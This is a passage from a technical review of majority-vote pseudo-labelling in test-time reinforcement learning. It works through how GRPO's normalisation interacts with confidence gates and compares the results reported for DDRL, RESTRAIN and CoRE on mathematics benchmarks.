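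These measurements also give a rough estimate of how much gating itself could disturb the update. On the first batch, the wrong labels turned the update by about 22 degrees. The 0.606 cosine between halves implies that dropping a random half of the questions would turn it by about 26 degrees, even with perfect labels. A gate doesn't drop questions at random, and the noise from dropping them averages out over many steps. But in a single step, a gate that halves coverage could disturb the update as much as the errors it is meant to remove.

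However, the comparison leaves out questions on which every rollout gets the same reward from the key, because the key's gradient is then zero. In the first batch, that excluded 92 of the 256 questions, and judging by the paper's other counts, the model seems to have got all 92 wrong every time. Majority voting can still reinforce a wrong answer on such questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the expected directions still agreed within the margin of error, but the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the key's update.

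Training with true rewards still gave better results. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-rollout majority vote on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5 percent with true rewards. The gap was much smaller for single answers. Majority-vote training seems mostly to make the model give its preferred answer more consistently, while training with true rewards more often changes which answer it prefers. Doubling the batch to 512 questions did not close the gap in a test at step 10, so something other than the error in each step must cause it. The cause may be accumulated error, since over nine steps the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs used a single model and lasted only 26 steps, so they can't show what happens later.

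### Pseudo-labels as rewards and as targets

Reinforcement learning may also be less vulnerable to wrong labels than ordinary supervised training, which trains the model to make the label more probable. Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in speech recognition in *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets*. They adapted a model trained on read-aloud audiobooks to recorded banking calls, using transcripts from a teacher model that contained errors. One version of the model learned to reproduce the teacher's transcripts. Another sampled four transcripts of each recording and was trained with GRPO, with higher rewards for transcripts closer to the teacher's.

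| Source of the transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | Student's errors, transcripts as targets | Student's errors, transcripts as rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny (weak teacher) | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 |
| Whisper Large-V3 (strong teacher) | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 |
| Human transcripts | – | 10.3 | 10.8 |

The numbers are word error rates in percent, and the student started at 66.4. Human transcripts worked about equally well as rewards and as targets. Machine transcripts worked much better as rewards, and the weak teacher's transcripts used as rewards gave a better student than the strong teacher's used as targets.

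The difference arises because GRPO trains on the student's own samples. Suppose the teacher wrote "lone" where the caller said "loan". Supervised training raises the probability of "lone" whether or not the student would ever write it. Under GRPO, if all four sampled transcripts contain "loan", they all lose the same amount of reward, and subtracting the group mean cancels the loss. The error has an effect only if at least one sample contains "lone". Before training, the teacher's wrong words appeared in only 10 to 30 percent of the student's samples. The supervised student copied nearly all of the teacher's errors, while the student trained on rewards copied 68 percent of them in transcripts with a single error and 27 percent in transcripts with eleven or more.

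When Kumar and colleagues ran supervised training first and GRPO second, much of the advantage disappeared. With the weak teacher, the error rate was 22.8 percent. The supervised stage had put the wrong words into more than 95 percent of the samples, so the rewards barely varied and GRPO could not correct the wrong words.

Majority voting has only part of this protection. It can't teach the model a wrong answer that the model never gives, but every pseudo-label comes from the model's own samples, and a vote-share gate admits a wrong label only if the model already gives that answer often. The student and teacher in the speech experiment were different models and tended to make different mistakes, whereas in TTRL the model is its own teacher. A transcript with one wrong word is also still mostly right, but a wrong final answer makes the whole label wrong.

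### When wrong labels do serious harm

Errors stop cancelling when the model makes the same mistake on many questions. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case in which majority-vote training led Qwen3-1.7B-Base to answer "1" to almost everything. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. The vote share meanwhile approached 100 percent, so a confidence threshold would have accepted nearly every majority label.

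Wrong majority labels also do more harm in long training runs than in runs of 26 steps. Wang and colleagues, who measured the distance between advantages, trained three Qwen3 models for two passes over about 17,000 questions. With majority votes, accuracy rose and then fell sharply. When they used the answer key to remove only the wrongly labelled questions, training stayed stable. In other runs, they used true labels for 20 percent of the questions and majority votes for the rest. The models did better when trained on only the 20 percent with true labels. This is strong evidence that discarding questions can help, although a real gate has no answer key to identify which ones to discard.

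Studies that deliberately corrupt the answer key find that models' tolerance for wrong labels varies widely. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models did nearly as well with up to 30 percent wrong labels as with clean ones. Qwen tolerated up to 70 percent on mathematics, but its performance on graph problems declined at 50 percent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, cites an experiment that drew the wrong labels from the model's own errors, which makes them more like the wrong labels majority voting produces. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

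The argument against gating is strongest when each update covers a few hundred varied questions, the model sees each question only a few times, and its mistakes are specific to each question. Test-time training often meets neither of the first two conditions. Zuo and colleagues, for example, made 80 passes over the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common direction in the key's gradients outweighs the differences between questions only once there are 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model. They also expect errors to build up when a model returns to the same questions. Hard questions make this worse. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder.

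A small set of wrong labels doesn't necessarily ruin a model. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) picked 32 questions on which Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a wrong majority answer with more than 40 percent of the votes, and trained the model on them with majority-vote rewards. After 100 steps, none of the pseudo-labels were correct and the rollouts were converging on the wrong answers, but the model had improved on AIME 2024 and on AMC problems outside the training set. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few questions changes the model only locally and leaves its general reasoning intact. The improvement on other problems doesn't help when the goal is to answer the training questions themselves, as it usually is in test-time training.

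## Where in the training update a gate takes effect

The harm from a wrong label also depends on how strongly the update acts on it. A gate can change that strength by removing a question from the data, changing its rewards, changing its advantages after GRPO has normalised them, or multiplying its loss by a weight. The same threshold can have quite different effects depending on where it is applied, because GRPO's normalisation undoes some changes made before it.

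The derivations below apply GRPO's formula to the four invented questions, so their numbers are worked examples and not measurements from training.

### Worked derivation: the push on each rollout

Let f be the fraction of a question's rollouts that get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. If the 32 rollouts in the update are a representative half of the 64 that voted, f equals the vote share. The mean reward is then f. A fraction f of the rewards lies 1 − f above the mean and the other 1 − f lies f below it, so the variance is

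$$f(1-f)^2 + (1-f)f^2 = f(1-f)$$

Dividing each distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the two possible advantages:

$$A^+ = \frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-f}}$$

Yan and colleagues use the formula for $A^+$ to argue for their gate. The table shows the results of both formulas for the four questions and for two extreme votes. The last two columns give the push of the whole question, explained below.

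| | Rewarded rollouts out of 32 | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not | Total push | Total push without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak vote | 2 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Q2 (wrong majority) | 10 | +1.48 | −0.67 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Q4 (correct majority) | 13 | +1.21 | −0.83 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Q3 (wrong majority) | 22 | +0.67 | −1.48 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Q1 (correct majority) | 24 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
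| Near-unanimous vote | 30 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A weaker vote gives each rewarded rollout a larger push. Q2's wrong rollouts get +1.48 each, while Q1's correct ones get +0.58. Yu and colleagues point out that this makes sense with an answer key, because a rare rewarded rollout is certainly a correct answer that the model seldom finds. With a majority vote, few rewarded rollouts mean that the model was unsure and the label is doubtful.

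Strong votes have the opposite problem, because they give dissenting rollouts large negative advantages. In Q3, every correct rollout disagrees with the vote and gets −1.48, more than twice the penalty on a correct rollout in Q2. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary GRPO training: as accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero while the few remaining failures got increasingly large negative ones. Failures identified by an answer key are wrong, but a rollout that disagrees with a vote may be correct.

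### Worked derivation: the push of a whole question

A weak vote has few rewarded rollouts, so a large push on each doesn't necessarily make a large push overall. Multiplying the positive advantage by the fraction of rollouts that get it gives

$$f\,A^+ = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

The negative side has the same total size, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also shows. This total is largest, at 0.5, when exactly half of the rollouts get the reward, and it is zero when they all do. Q2 and Q3 have the same total because their 10 and 22 rewarded rollouts are equally far from 16.

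Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the corresponding result for the update itself. For one question,

$$g = \sqrt{f(1-f)}\;(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that would make the rewarded rollouts more likely and $\bar s_-$ is the same average for the others. They describe the first factor as the length of the update, which is right only if the difference in brackets has the same length for every question.

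The paper also compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its total push is f(1 − f), shown in the last column of the table. A vote of 2 in 32 has about 23 percent of the influence of an even split without the division, and 48 percent with it. Normalisation therefore does amplify weak votes, but a very weak vote still counts for less than an even split, and the division amplifies near-unanimous votes just as much.

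With a threshold of 0.9, every question that passes has a total push of at most 0.3. The random part of the update, which comes from accidental features of individual rollouts, doesn't shrink in the same way, because the squares of GRPO's advantages add up to the number of rollouts unless the vote is unanimous. This noise is roughly the same size whether 2, 16 or 30 of the 32 rollouts agree. A high threshold therefore selects the questions with the cleanest labels but the least useful signal relative to noise.

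One experiment with a gate on the data fits this account. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes, as a baseline, a rule that trains only on "easy" questions with a high vote share. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 14,000 mathematics questions, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 42.8 percent with this filter, 42.2 with plain majority voting and 51.4 with the answer key, so the filter closed almost none of the gap. When the model was trained on 5,000 synthetic questions, the filter scored 41.6 and plain voting 41.8. The filter may have failed to help because the model had little left to learn from the easy questions, because the filter let through confident errors, or both.

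### Why a factor on the rewards cancels

Suppose a gate expresses doubt about a question by multiplying all of its rewards by a factor c between 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so

$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\operatorname{mean}(r)}{c\operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

and the advantages stay the same. Only the tiny constant in GRPO's denominator prevents exact cancellation. If it is 0.0001, multiplying Q4's rewards by 0.01 leaves the advantages at 98 percent of their original size. Multiplying them by exactly 0 makes every advantage 0. A reward factor can therefore switch a question off, but it can't turn it down.

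The table shows what happens when Q4 fails a gate that acts at each of the four points.

| Where the gate acts | What it does | Majority rollouts | Other rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Removes the question | – | – |
| Reward | Sets every reward to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | Multiplies every reward by 0.1 | +1.21 | −0.83 |
| Advantage | Multiplies every advantage by 0.1 | +0.12 | −0.08 |
| Loss | Multiplies the question's loss by 0.1 | +0.12 in effect | −0.08 in effect |

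Mehrish and Vascon apply their question-level gate to the loss for this reason, and *RESTRAIN* also multiplies the loss by a weight for each question. Scaling the advantages has nearly the same effect as scaling the loss. The main difference appears in the many GRPO implementations that include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Weighting the loss can shrink that penalty too, while weighting the advantages leaves it unchanged.

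Removing a question also has a slightly different effect from zeroing its rewards. If two of four questions pass, each of those two counts for half of the update when the program averages over only the questions that remain, but for a quarter when the rejected questions stay in the batch with zero advantages. AdamW, the optimiser that Yan and colleagues and Yu and colleagues use, often reduces this difference because it rescales updates according to the size of recent ones. It won't remove the difference entirely, because coverage changes from batch to batch.

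The cancellation also affects rewards that look graded. With Yan and colleagues' vote-share reward, if all the other rollouts get 0, the share is a common factor and drops out, so Q1's 0.75 and Q3's 0.69 have no effect. The vote share matters only when other rollouts for the same question have nonzero rewards, because it then changes the ratio between the rewards.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a recommendation system. The models write lists of films, books or music in reply to Reddit requests, each of which several people have usually answered. One version of the reward was the fraction of those people who had named a title. After GRPO's division, a list that includes a title named by 1 person in 40 can get the same advantage as one that includes a title named by all 40. A run with this reward on a 3-billion-parameter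 Llama model diverged after about 850 steps. With a control on list length, the same reward worked about as well as a 0-or-1 reward on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, so Li and colleagues treat the amplification as a worst case.

A factor on the rewards cancels only when the program divides by each question's own standard deviation. In Dr. GRPO, which skips this division, the factor carries through to the advantages. It also mostly carries through when the program divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as Li and colleagues tried.

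### Worked derivation: abstention with penalties

If a gate withholds the positive reward and every rollout gets the same reward, the question contributes no advantages. That changes if the method still penalises some answers. Suppose a question fails the gate, 4 of its 32 rollouts get a reward of −0.1 and the other 28 get 0. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards together changes nothing, so they are equivalent to 0 for the 4 penalised rollouts and 1 for the other 28. Then f is 28/32 and

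$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{4}{28}} \approx +0.38, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{28}{4}} \approx -2.65$$

Each of the 28 rollouts gets a positive advantage, including those with a wrong majority answer that the gate was meant to hold back. The size of the penalty makes no difference, so a reward of −0.01 would give the same advantages as −1.

The push can be much larger on a scattered vote. If a method gave all the scattered rollouts in Q2 the same penalty, 17 of the 32 rollouts in the update would have a negative reward. The other 15, 10 with the wrong majority answer and 5 with the correct answer, would each get about +1.06. Under plain majority voting, those 10 would get +1.48 and those 5 would get −0.67. The penalties are better for the correct answer, but the wrong majority answer still gets twice as much total push. Yan and colleagues' entropy condition exempts some rare answers from the penalty,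 so the effect would usually be smaller in their method.

Leaving out the normalisation would reduce this effect but not remove it. The probabilities of all the answers add up to 1, so lowering some raises others. A method that penalises rare answers will therefore tend to make common ones more likely, whether or not it gives them a positive label.

The small entropy term in Yan and colleagues' reward can produce a full-sized update even for a question with no positive or negative label. Suppose half of the rollouts belong to answers 0.02 nats below the question's average entropy and the other half to answers 0.02 nats above it. Their rewards are +0.002 and −0.002, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of about +1 and −1. The update would then train the model towards its more confident wording on questions where the vote was too weak to pass the gate.

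*RESTRAIN* avoids the problem by making its change after the normalisation. When the vote is too weak, it sets the rewards to zero and subtracts a constant from every advantage.

With rewards of more than two values, the division can also change the direction of the update. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 3, and two rollouts per group. The answer worth 1 is below the average of 1.33, so an update without the division would make it slightly less likely. With two rollouts, the division keeps only which one scored higher. The answer worth 1 scores higher than one of the other answers and lower than the other, so on average it gets no push. Larger groups keep more information, but the example shows that mixing positive labels, penalties and bonuses in one reward can have effects that are hard to predict from the reward formula.

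### Debiased and Denoised test-time Reinforcement Learning

Yu and colleagues designed Debiased and Denoised test-time Reinforcement Learning (DDRL) to address this problem with weak votes. It first applies the selection step described earlier, with at most 16 majority rollouts in each group of 32. It then replaces GRPO's advantages with a fixed +1 for rollouts that match the majority answer and −1 for those that don't. After the reinforcement learning has finished, it adds a round of ordinary supervised training.

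The selection rule is meant to avoid the unreliable middle band of answer frequencies. Yu and colleagues first saw this band on MATH-500 and then confirmed it on 933 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, where it lay between 5 and 45 votes out of 64.

Their explanation uses Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer with vote share x is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid x)}{P(\text{incorrect}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{incorrect})}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{correct})}{p(x\mid\text{incorrect})}$$

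The last fraction compares how often correct and incorrect answers get that vote share. It is very small for low vote shares and very large for high ones. In the middle, correct and incorrect answers get the same vote share about equally often, so the vote share gives little information and small changes in it can shift the odds a great deal.

By these cut-offs, Q2's 20 votes, Q3's 44 and Q4's 26 all fall in the unreliable band, and only Q1's 48 are outside it. From this band, DDRL drops only the medium-frequency answers that lost the vote, and a majority answer still supplies the positive examples however few votes it has. In Q2, sparing the correct rollouts helps, but the total push towards the wrong answer hardly changes, from 10 rollouts at +1.48 in TTRL to 16 at +1 in DDRL. Q3 gets no such benefit, because the total push against its correct answer is about −12 under either method.

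The selection may also increase the influence of very weak votes. When 16 or fewer of the 64 rollouts are majority rollouts, the rule keeps all of them, while choosing half of the 64 at random would keep about half of them. Yu and colleagues, however, write that low-consensus rollouts are less likely to enter training.

### What fixed advantages change

A fixed advantage of +1 or −1 equals twice the 0-or-1 reward, minus 1. Bay and Yearick explain that subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average update if the rollouts are a fair sample from the current model. For such a sample, and treating the label as given, fixed advantages therefore give about twice the update of Dr. GRPO on average. The total push is 2f(1 − f), which matches GRPO's 0.5 at an even split. For very weak or near-unanimous votes, it is about half of GRPO's, such as 0.12 against 0.24 for a vote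 of 2 in 32.

DDRL's selection rule balances its groups, so they are not a fair sample of the rollouts. If the majority answer has between 16 and 48 of the 64 votes, the selected group has 16 rollouts that match it and 16 that don't. This makes f equal to 0.5, so GRPO's advantages would already be +1 and −1. All four invented questions fall in this range, so for them the second part of DDRL adds nothing to the first. The second part matters only when the majority answer has fewer than 16 votes, or more than 48, which leaves fewer than 16 dissenting rollouts to select.

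Yu and colleagues tracked the mean advantage during training to show that their method, DDRL, behaves differently from TTRL. On MATH-500, DDRL's mean started strongly negative and became positive as the model improved, while TTRL's stayed near zero. GRPO's advantages add up to zero for every question by construction, even when rewarded and unrewarded rollouts get very different advantages. Yu and colleagues therefore seem mistaken in reading TTRL's flat line on AIME 2024 as a sign that it barely distinguishes positive from negative rollouts. The change in DDRL's mean does show that the balance of positive and negative examples shifts with the strength of the votes.

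### Results for each part of DDRL

In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Yu and colleagues removed GRPO's normalisation from TTRL and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 15.8 to 20.6 percent on AIME 2024 and from 73.0 to 75.0 percent on MATH-500. The table shows pass@1, in percent, as they added the three parts of DDRL one at a time.

| Model | Benchmark | TTRL | With selection | With selection and fixed advantages | With all three parts |
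|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 17.3 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| | AMC | 48.9 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 52.9 |
| | MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 74.6 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | AMC | 40.7 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| | MATH-500 | 72.2 | 72.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| | AMC | 32.3 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 38.6 |
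| | MATH-500 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.6 |

Selection alone lowered the score in three of the nine comparisons: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-3B, and AMC for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The MATH-500 drop was only 0.2 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that cleaner examples may not be enough for some models if the advantages stay distorted. Adding fixed advantages reversed both losses for Qwen2.5-3B, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell further below TTRL on AMC.

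For that smaller model, selection seems to add nothing once the advantages are changed. Removing the normalisation alone gave 20.6 on AIME 2024 and 75.0 on MATH-500, while selection with fixed advantages gave 20.2 and 74.6. This is the closest available test of whether the filter is needed once weak votes have less influence, but it does not cover AMC or the other two models, and the two changes to the advantages differ slightly.

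Most of these differences are small, and each setting has only one score. On AIME 2024, a gain of 4.8 points is about one and a half problems. Mehrish and Vascon tested majority voting with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 and found an average of 20.0 percent with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so 15.8 and 20.6 are both within one standard deviation of that average. On MATH-500 their standard deviation was 0.7 points, so the 2-point gain from removing the normalisation is more likely to be real. The Llama gains on AMC are larger, but the changed balance of the group may explain them.

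The largest gain for the 1.5-billion-parameter model came from the third part, which doesn't use a gate. After reinforcement learning, the model answers each question 128 times, and a program keeps a few rollouts that match the majority answer, however small the majority is. Five passes of supervised training on these raised the average from 47.0 to 52.9. Continuing the reinforcement learning changed the scores by at most a point, with no clear gain, and took 15 to 72 minutes per benchmark, compared with 3 to 5 minutes for the supervised stage. For the other two models, the supervised stage added only about 0.1 points.

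With all three parts, DDRL averaged 52.9 percent over the three benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 45.9 percent for TTRL. The DDRL and TTRL averages were 41.6 and 40.3 percent for Qwen2.5-3B, 39.8 and 35.3 for Llama, and 65.3 and 63.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Without the supervised stage, the gains for the first three models were 1.1, 1.2 and 4.4 points. Yu and colleagues call the fixed advantages a deliberately conservative choice and suggest that scaling them by confidence might work better.

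## Graded weights instead of a cut-off

DDRL assigns the same fixed advantages whether the majority answer has 17 of 64 votes or 47. Other methods vary the strength of the pseudo-reward with the evidence, as SoftMatch does for images. A near-tie then still contributes a little to training, and a small change in the votes doesn't switch a question's pseudo-reward from full strength to zero.

### RESTRAIN: every answer as a possible label

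In RESTRAIN, Yu and colleagues (a different group from DDRL's) start from the observation that the correct answer appears among 64 rollouts much more often than it wins the vote. For each question the model writes 16 rollouts. RESTRAIN then runs GRPO's calculation once for every distinct answer $a_j$, each time as if $a_j$ were the key, and adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = u \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_k g(f_k)}, \qquad g(f) = e^{-(1-f)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

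Here $f_j$ is the fraction of rollouts that give $a_j$, and $u$ is a weight for the whole question. The function $g$ is a bell curve centred at 1 so that it rises with $f$. A small $\sigma$ gives nearly all the weight to the majority answer, and a large one spreads it almost evenly across the answers.

Much depends on $\sigma$. Suppose, for example, that the 16 rollouts split 7, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, roughly Q4's proportions. At the start of an update, before clipping has any effect, the weighted losses add up to a single net advantage for each rollout. The last column gives the average accuracy that Yu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B-Base over six benchmarks at each setting. The untrained model scores 38.0.

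| $\sigma$ | Majority (7 votes) | Runner-up (5 votes) | Single-vote answers | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (majority only) | +1.13 | −0.88 | −0.88 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | +0.70 | −0.35 | −0.78 | 42.2 |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 51.0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.17 | 37.0 |

At $\sigma = 1$ the update favours the rarest answers. When the key is an answer that only one rollout gave, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87, and the weights don't fall off steeply enough to offset it. This may be why training collapsed at that setting.

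At $\sigma = 0.5$ the weights work like a graded gate. The majority's advantage is about 9 percent of its plain-voting value on the split vote in the table, and about 41 percent on a vote in Q1's proportions (12, 2, 1 and 1). Yu and colleagues argue that a question supplies a valid positive signal as long as one rollout is correct. That holds for the loss term that uses the correct answer as its key, but the other terms can outweigh it. In Q3's proportions, with 11 votes for a wrong answer, 4 for the correct one and 1 for another, each correct rollout still gets a net −0.53, compared with −1.48 under plain voting.

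### RESTRAIN: a penalty for scattered votes

If no answer gets at least 3 of the 16 votes, RESTRAIN sets all rewards to zero and subtracts 1 from every advantage, which makes every rollout for the question less likely. Yu and colleagues say this encourages the model to look for other lines of reasoning.

The average effect of the penalty is more specific than that. Let $E$ be the event that no answer reaches the required count, and $\delta$ the size of the penalty. The gradient of a group's probability is that probability times the sum of $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ over its rollouts $y_i$, so averaging the penalty over all the groups the model might produce gives, up to a constant factor,

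$$-\delta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}_E \sum_i \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\Big] = -\delta\, \nabla P(E)$$

The penalty therefore trains the model to make scattered votes less likely. It rewards agreement on some answer, whichever answer that is.

The remaining part, the question weight $u$, is the function $g$ applied to the majority's vote share in a sample from the model before training. It stays fixed throughout training. When Yu and colleagues recomputed it from the current model, training collapsed after about 100 steps.

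### How solid RESTRAIN's gains are

Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 14,000 mathematics questions, averaged 51.0 percent across six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, 42.2 with plain voting and 51.4 with the answer key. The abstract describes RESTRAIN as nearly matching training with true labels, though much of the match comes from MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, where RESTRAIN scored 80.9 and the answer key 73.7. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the averages were 46.1 with RESTRAIN, 40.0 with plain voting and 49.0 with the answer key, so RESTRAIN closed about two thirds of the gap between the other two. OctoThinker, an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged 35.8 across the six benchmarks with RESTRAIN, 30.6 with plain voting and 39.6 with the answer key.

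The parts of the method depend on each other. Without the penalty, the average fell to 42.1, about the same as plain voting, so the soft labels and question weights achieved nothing measurable alone. With the penalty but a single majority label, training collapsed and the average fell to 37.5. Removing the question weights lowered the average to 47.7. The whole loss was on the two science benchmarks, as the mathematics average was 46.3 without the weights and 46.1 with them.

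Each setting works best only within a very narrow range. The table uses the same six-benchmark average to show how results changed as Yu and colleagues varied the vote count that triggers the penalty, and then the size of the penalty.

| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | Accuracy (%) | Size of penalty $\delta$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.5 | 0 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 51.0 | 0.1 | 44.0 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 1 | 51.0 |
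| 8 | 37.5 | 2 | 39.1 |

Changing the required count from 3 votes to 2 removed nearly all the benefit. Yu and colleagues ran these sweeps on the same benchmarks as the main comparison, so the benchmark answers indirectly influenced the choice of settings. The row for 8 votes is identical to the "no soft labels" row in another table on all six benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. Their "16 seeds" appear to be 16 sampled answers per question from one trained model, so the variation between training runs is unknown. A gain of nearly 9 points is large, but a single peak this sharp needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it.

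### CoRE: a graph of agreeing rollouts

Mehrish and Vascon weight rollouts by how well they support each other. CoRE treats the 64 rollouts for a question as points in a graph and links two of them only if they give the same answer. The strength of the link depends on how similar the texts are:

$$A_{ij} = 0.1 + 0.9 \cdot \frac{1+\cos(h_i, h_j)}{2}$$

Here $h_i$ is a vector of weighted counts of the four-character sequences in rollout $i$, and the cosine compares two such vectors. CoRE then multiplies each link by $\sqrt{w_i w_j}$, where $w_i = e^{(c_i - c_{\max})/0.25}$ and $c_i$ is the rollout's mean token log-probability. A rollout that is 0.25 nats per token less confident than the most confident one has a $w_i$ of about 0.37.

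An iterative procedure finds the group to trust. Every rollout starts with an equal share $x_i$ of the total weight, and each step multiplies that share by the strength of the rollout's links to the others:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i\, \frac{(Wx)_i}{x^\top W x}$$

$W$ is the matrix of links, slightly adjusted so that a lone rollout cannot win. The weight gradually concentrates on one group, whose answer becomes the pseudo-label.

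### When 8 rollouts can beat 24

Suppose $n$ correct rollouts have links of strength $c$ among themselves, and $m$ wrong ones have links of strength $c_w$. A correct rollout's connection to the rest is the correct group's total weight times $\mu = c(1 - 1/n)$, because a rollout has no link to itself. For the wrong group the factor is $\mu_w = c_w(1 - 1/m)$. So if $\rho$ is the weight of the correct group divided by that of the wrong one, each step turns it into

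$$\rho \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\mu}{\mu_w}\,\rho^2$$

The ratio grows if it starts above $\mu_w/\mu$ and shrinks to zero if it starts below. Equal starting shares make the initial ratio $n/m$, so the correct group wins only if

$$\frac{c}{c_w} > \frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

For 8 correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the right-hand side is 23/7, so the correct rollouts must be about 3.3 times as coherent as the wrong ones, before accounting for confidence.

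CoRE's formula limits how large a majority coherence alone can overturn. Weighted counts are never negative, so the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and every link between 0.55 and 1. The ratio $c/c_w$ therefore can't exceed about 1.8, and 8 correct rollouts could overturn at most 13 wrong ones. Mehrish and Vascon acknowledge that the graph should rarely beat the vote by itself.

Confidence multiplies the bar by $e^{-d/0.25}$, where $d$ is the correct group's lead in log-probability per token. With equal coherence, 8 rollouts beat 24 once $d$ reaches about 0.30 nats. The lead averaged 0.78 nats on the ten questions where CoRE overturned a wrong majority. Typical leads may be much smaller, since Yan and colleagues found that the average token entropy of correct and incorrect rollouts differed by only 0.03 to 0.08 nats. Leads of that size would leave the bar between 2.4 and 2.9, which is still too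 high for the correct group to clear.

In the geometry question mentioned earlier, 8 correct rollouts faced 14 wrong ones and led by only 0.05 nats. The bar without confidence is 1.86, just above the maximum, and confidence lowers it to about 1.5. This is consistent with the result, in which plain voting, confidence-weighted voting and the graph without confidence all chose the wrong answer, while the graph with confidence chose the right one. But on the 128 questions of that test, CoRE also replaced 4 correct majority labels with wrong ones, for a net gain of 6.

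### What CoRE grades

CoRE's reward for a rollout is the strength of its links to the winning group, divided by the highest link strength among rollouts for the same question. Rollouts with a different answer have no links to the group and get 0. Rollouts with the winning answer usually get between about 0.55 and 1, so the grading only distinguishes between rollouts that agree on the answer.

CoRE weights each question by the average link strength within its winning group. It applies this weight to the loss because GRPO would cancel it in the reward. For a uniform group of $n$ rollouts with link strength $c$, the weight is $c(1 - 1/n)$. Q1's 48 votes would give 0.98c and Q2's 20 votes 0.95c, while a group of 2 would give 0.5c. The weight falls sharply only for tiny groups, and otherwise depends mostly on how similarly the winning rollouts are worded. CoRE therefore gives Q1 and Q2 nearly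 the same weight unless their texts differ in coherence, whereas a vote-share gate treats them very differently.

### CoRE's results over 42 settings

Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models on six benchmarks, with three random seeds for each combination. They also ran two control methods, one with the graph but no confidence and one with a confidence-weighted vote but no graph. The averages for the controls are calculated from their averages for each model family.

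| Reward rule | Average gain over the untrained model (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain majority voting | +20.4 |
| Graph without confidence | +19.5 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | +20.5 |
| CoRE | +21.7 |

CoRE beat plain voting in 27 settings, lost in 13 and tied in 2. Its advantage was concentrated on the Level 4 and Level 5 subsets of MATH-500, the hardest questions, where it won 13 of 14 comparisons. On the full MATH-500, it lost to plain voting for six of the seven models, by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

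On AIME 2024, CoRE beat plain voting in three comparisons, lost in three and tied in one. None of these differences is convincing, because the standard deviation across seeds reached 5.5 points for plain voting and 4.2 for CoRE. CoRE's largest gain over voting was 7.5 points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, but the confidence-weighted vote did better there (36.2 percent against CoRE's 28.7).

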